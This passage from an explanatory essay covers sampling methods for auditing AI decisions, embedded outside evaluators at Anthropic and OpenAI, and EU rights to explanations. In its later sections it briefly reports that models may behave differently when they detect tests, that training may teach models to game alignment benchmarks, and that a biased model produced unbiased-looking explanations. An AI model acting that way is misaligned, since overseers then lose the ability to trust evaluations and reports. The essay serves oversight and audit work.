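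The auditor now has 24 low-confidence errors and their explanations to study. A simple random sample of 100 would have given her about 12 such errors. She can look for a common cause among the 24 without concluding that the model is usually this bad.

The estimate came within half a point of the truth partly by luck. Its standard error, or typical error, is about 4.4 points, slightly more than the 4.0 points of a simple random sample. Most of the error comes from the medium-confidence group, which makes up half the population but supplied only 20 cases. A different division would have served her better:

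| How the auditor draws 100 cases | Typical error, overall accuracy | Typical error, low-confidence group |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 4.0 points | about 9 points |
| 20 high, 20 medium, 60 low | 4.4 points | 6.3 points |
| 12 high, 48 medium, 40 low | 3.6 points | 7.7 points |

Statisticians can divide a sample among groups by drawing most cases from those that are large or unpredictable. To calculate the exact division, the auditor would need to know the system's accuracy on each group in advance, but a rough guess or a small pilot sample gets her most of the benefit.

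The bank must also commit to the groups before seeing the results. Otherwise it could move the line between medium and low confidence to shift errors into whichever group had the smaller weight. The draw within each group must still be random, because weighting the groups does not correct for hand-picking cases within them.

### Who chooses in practice

The developers of the most capable AI models have begun to let outside assessors work inside their companies. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see that information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

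Anthropic can't veto the six evaluators' reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it can require the evaluators to redact certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Redactions had a large effect on the report METR published three weeks later on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's evaluators state in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended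 on them, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

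Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. Their main calculation from benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval doesn't account for the choice of which models to include, just as an auditor's margin of error doesn't account for the bank having selected the cases.

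The redactions could bias what readers see even if Anthropic had no wish to flatter itself. The best evidence that AI speeds up research may well be a detailed account of how it does so, which is also what rivals would learn most from. If that account were redacted, readers would see a weaker case for acceleration than METR did. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

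METR could also compare Anthropic's public risk report with the private version. According to Brinsa, the public report in August put the speed-up of Anthropic's research at less than twofold, while the private version called it plausible that the true figure was higher. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agree with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low, but think the models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

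Outside assessments don't always involve such heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions. METR stated in the report that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive or undermine their developers, described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further conditions.

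| Assessment | Access | What the company can keep out of the report | What the assessor can tell readers about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, November report | Records and interviews; Anthropic could decline requests | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, a handful of models, select evaluations; OpenAI decides on further requests | Results on internal-only models; OpenAI can also request redactions of non-public information | Which requests OpenAI declined, and how this affected the conclusions |
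| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope | Statements by staff that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently; OpenAI can also request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | The conditions of the work, and how redactions or a refusal to confirm limit the conclusions |

Transluce has promised to report declined requests, which gives readers some idea of what share OpenAI refuses. Readers can worry less if OpenAI refuses two requests out of 40 than if it refuses 20. Transluce will also give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management will see what the public can't. However, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

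In these arrangements, the company usually sets the scope of the assessment and the assessor chooses what to examine within it. For example, OpenAI has limited the first phase of METR's alignment assessment to OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. Mowshowitz reports that METR can sample the records from that run and set its own priorities. METR could therefore draw a fair sample, but its results would describe only that run, not OpenAI's models in general.

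Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that in early December Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, possibly too far for Apollo to determine whether the models can act against users.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers much of the talk about auditing premature because companies don't yet make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could verify or refute. This objection applies even to an assessor with unlimited access. Such an assessor could use a random sample to test the claim "fewer than 1% of these transcripts contain deception", provided that everyone agrees on what deception is, but not the claim "our models are safe". Cotra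 wants the evidence itself to be public, so that safety standards don't depend on opaque judgment.

### Letting affected people choose the case

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, so neither the company nor the auditor chooses which case to explain. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who couldn't get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula alone wasn't enough.

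Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to a clear explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them. The right applies even when a person makes the decision using the system's output, and the Act counts most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The right was originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until December 2027 at the latest for lending models. The proposal wouldn't delay Article 86 itself, but the right depends on that classification, so where the postponement applies, a lender could argue that applicants can't use the right yet. The GDPR right doesn't depend on this timetable.

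These requests make it hard for a bank to choose flattering cases, because it can't predict which refusals it will have to explain. But the requests don't produce a random sample. Suppose the bank refuses 400 people, 80 of them wrongly. If 30% of the wrongly refused ask for an explanation and 10% of the others do, the bank will explain 24 wrong refusals and 32 right ones. Anyone who collected the replies would find that 43% of the explained refusals were wrong, compared with 20% of all refusals. They would learn nothing about mistaken approvals, because someone who got a loan with a forged payslip has no reason to ask.

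The bank also still chooses the explanation. Hinns and colleagues imagine an applicant, Alice, who uses her GDPR right to an explanation and learns that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and succeeds, but never finds out that the bank would have accepted her the first time if she had been a man. The Court of Justice indicated that a company might satisfy its duty to explain by telling a person how far different data would have changed the result, as the bank told Alice. An auditor could keep the bank from choosing explanations case by case by having it commit to a rule for ranking them before any requests arrive.

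### What a fair draw can't fix

A random sample represents only the list it came from. Last year's applications may not resemble next year's, particularly if the bank starts advertising to students. Stratified results help if the accuracy within each group stays the same. If high-confidence decisions fell to 10% of the total, medium-confidence ones fell to 30%, and low-confidence ones rose to 60%, the auditor could reweight her old results and predict 71% accuracy.

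With advanced AI models, the list may leave out the most dangerous period. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects to testing only the final version of a model shortly before release, because some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, when the company is already using the model internally. Even a random sample of the released model's outputs would contain no cases from that earlier period.

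A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test, which Apollo lists as another weakness of such testing. Sampling from logs of ordinary use reduces the problem, because the model acted before anyone chose which cases to examine. The auditor should therefore prefer last month's real applications to a set she has written herself. But some dangerous situations rarely or never occur in ordinary use, and for those she has to build a test that the model might recognize. Cotra raises a related doubt about published alignment benchmarks, since it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them.

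Random sampling also doesn't help if the explanations are unfaithful in every case. Hinns and colleagues cite earlier work in which a biased model produced LIME explanations that looked unbiased. LIME makes altered copies of each input that often look unlike real data, so a model can discriminate on real applications but not on the copies. If the auditor drew 300 of the model's decisions at random, she might read 300 reassuring explanations, and she could conclude from the 3/n rule only that nearly all the other explanations were reassuring too.

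If the overseer can run the model, she can catch an explanation that omits the postcode's influence as she would test for gender discrimination, by changing one fact in a real application. If the explanation gives no weight to the postcode but substituting another real postcode changes the decision, she can count the contradiction as a failure and apply the same bound. Changing only the postcode could still miss a bias that depends on several facts together.

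The availability of experts limits how many cases these procedures can cover. If an expert needs half an hour to check a decision and its explanation, 60 cases take 30 hours, 300 take nearly four working weeks, and 3,000 take about nine months. Contested cases need at least two experts, who may disagree.

The auditor can save time by testing the explanations for only some of the decisions she checks. Suppose she needs five minutes to see whether a decision met the bank's written standard and another half hour to test its explanation. She could check 300 decisions in 25 hours, then test the explanations for 60 of them in another 30. If she found no failures, she could put upper bounds of 1% on the rate of wrong decisions and 5% on the rate of bad explanations in 55 hours. She should draw the 60 at random rather than pick ones that look interesting, and the bank should not know in advance which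 they will be.
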